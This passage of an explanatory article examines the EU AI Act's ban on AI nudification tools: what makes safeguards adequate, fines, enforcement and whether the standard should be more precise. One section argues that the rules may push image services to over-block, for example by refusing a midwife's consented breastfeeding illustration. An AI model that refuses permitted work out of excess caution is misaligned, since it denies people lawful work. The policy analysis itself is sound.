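Under the recital, safeguards "could include" these measures. ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* describes them as examples rather than a universal checklist, which is the natural reading. A provider need not adopt every measure on the list and could use one that isn't on it, such as steering during generation.

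The measures must be reasonable for the specific system, and to be adequate they must match the state of the art and work in practice. What is reasonable depends partly on how the provider releases the system, so hosts are expected to do more because they can. The recital suggests that providers who keep control of a system, as hosts do, could also track and report misuse. For corrective measures, it makes allowance for open-source releases.

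The state of the art also changes. On 16 November, OpenAI released a classifier for new child abuse images, free to vetted organisations. This weakened the argument a small service might have made that it could not obtain one.

The January paywall was a usage restriction, so it could not have been adequate alone under this standard. The company says it has designed Grok's present safeguards to refuse explicit requests, but test results are needed to show whether they are adequate.

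### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of up to €700 million.

For small and medium-sized enterprises, the cap is the lower of the two amounts, as Jarovsky explains. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €140,000. That is a weak deterrent when all of its income may come from abuse, although the ban also makes it unlawful to offer the app.

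National authorities and the Commission's AI Office share enforcement. Under recitals 31 and 32, the AI Office supervises systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and the Commission supervises AI embedded in very large platforms. A case about Grok inside X would probably go to the Commission, while a small nudification app would go to a national regulator. Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*, published around the time of the June vote, quotes one national regulator as saying the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined at the EU level".

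Victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. On the day the bans took effect, the Commission used the DSA to ask Google Play, the Apple App Store, Google Search and Meta how they limit the spread of nudification apps. Pressing app stores is sensible because deepfake pornography apps have had more than 705 million downloads worldwide, according to Euronews, and there are far fewer app stores than apps.

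### Should the standard be more precise?

The main objection to "reasonable and adequate" is that a provider cannot know in advance whether it complies. Neither the article nor the recital specifies an acceptable failure rate, a set of test prompts or a minimum number of layers. Two honest engineers could disagree about whether a service with a 0.5% failure rate "reliably" prevents abuse.

This uncertainty may encourage providers to block too much, because the ban adds a possible fine for missed violations but no penalty for false blocks. Under the blocking rule given earlier, a provider that treats a miss as 99 times as bad as a false block starts blocking when the probability of a violation reaches 1%. If it came to treat a miss as 999 times as bad, it would start blocking at 0.1%.

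Suppose a midwife is making a breastfeeding leaflet. She uploads a photo of a mother who has agreed to appear in it and asks for an illustration of the baby feeding. The picture may be lawful because the mother consented, but the service cannot verify her consent and loses almost nothing by refusing.

Recital 14 addresses part of this objection by describing the bans as "closely tailored", since they cover only realistic depictions of identifiable people and leave consensual material alone. A service that follows those limits carefully can still generate a nude of an invented person for an art student. Services should therefore feel pressure to over-block mostly when editing photos of real people, where the risk of abuse is also highest. Blocking legitimate edits would still do harm, but much less than a general ban on nudity.

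Some campaigners want a stricter rule. AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* calls for a ban on AI "that can be used to create sexual deepfakes" and points out that the tools include general-purpose software such as face-swapping apps. Such a rule would be easier to understand, but taken literally, it would ban almost every capable image editor, however good its safeguards. Recital 12 instead leaves providers free to develop the technical capability. This freedom is useful in practice because steering methods such as Safe Latent Diffusion work only if the model has learned what nudity looks like.

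An open standard has advantages over a fixed list of safeguards or a fixed failure rate. A list written in 2024 might have required word blocklists and not mentioned reasoning monitors. It would also reward providers for the number of layers they used, even though Alotaibi and Ahmed found that one safeguard out of seven accounted for nearly all of the effect. A provider could meet a fixed failure rate by choosing easier test prompts.

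Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by requiring a standard test, similar to the one already described for comparing services. They could avoid locking in current technology by making the required result stricter as safeguards improve.

The Commission could do some of this in its guidelines on the two bans. It published a draft on 2 December 2026 and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Guidelines cannot change the article, and a court could interpret it differently, but a provider that had followed a clear official test would find it much easier to justify its safeguards to a regulator.
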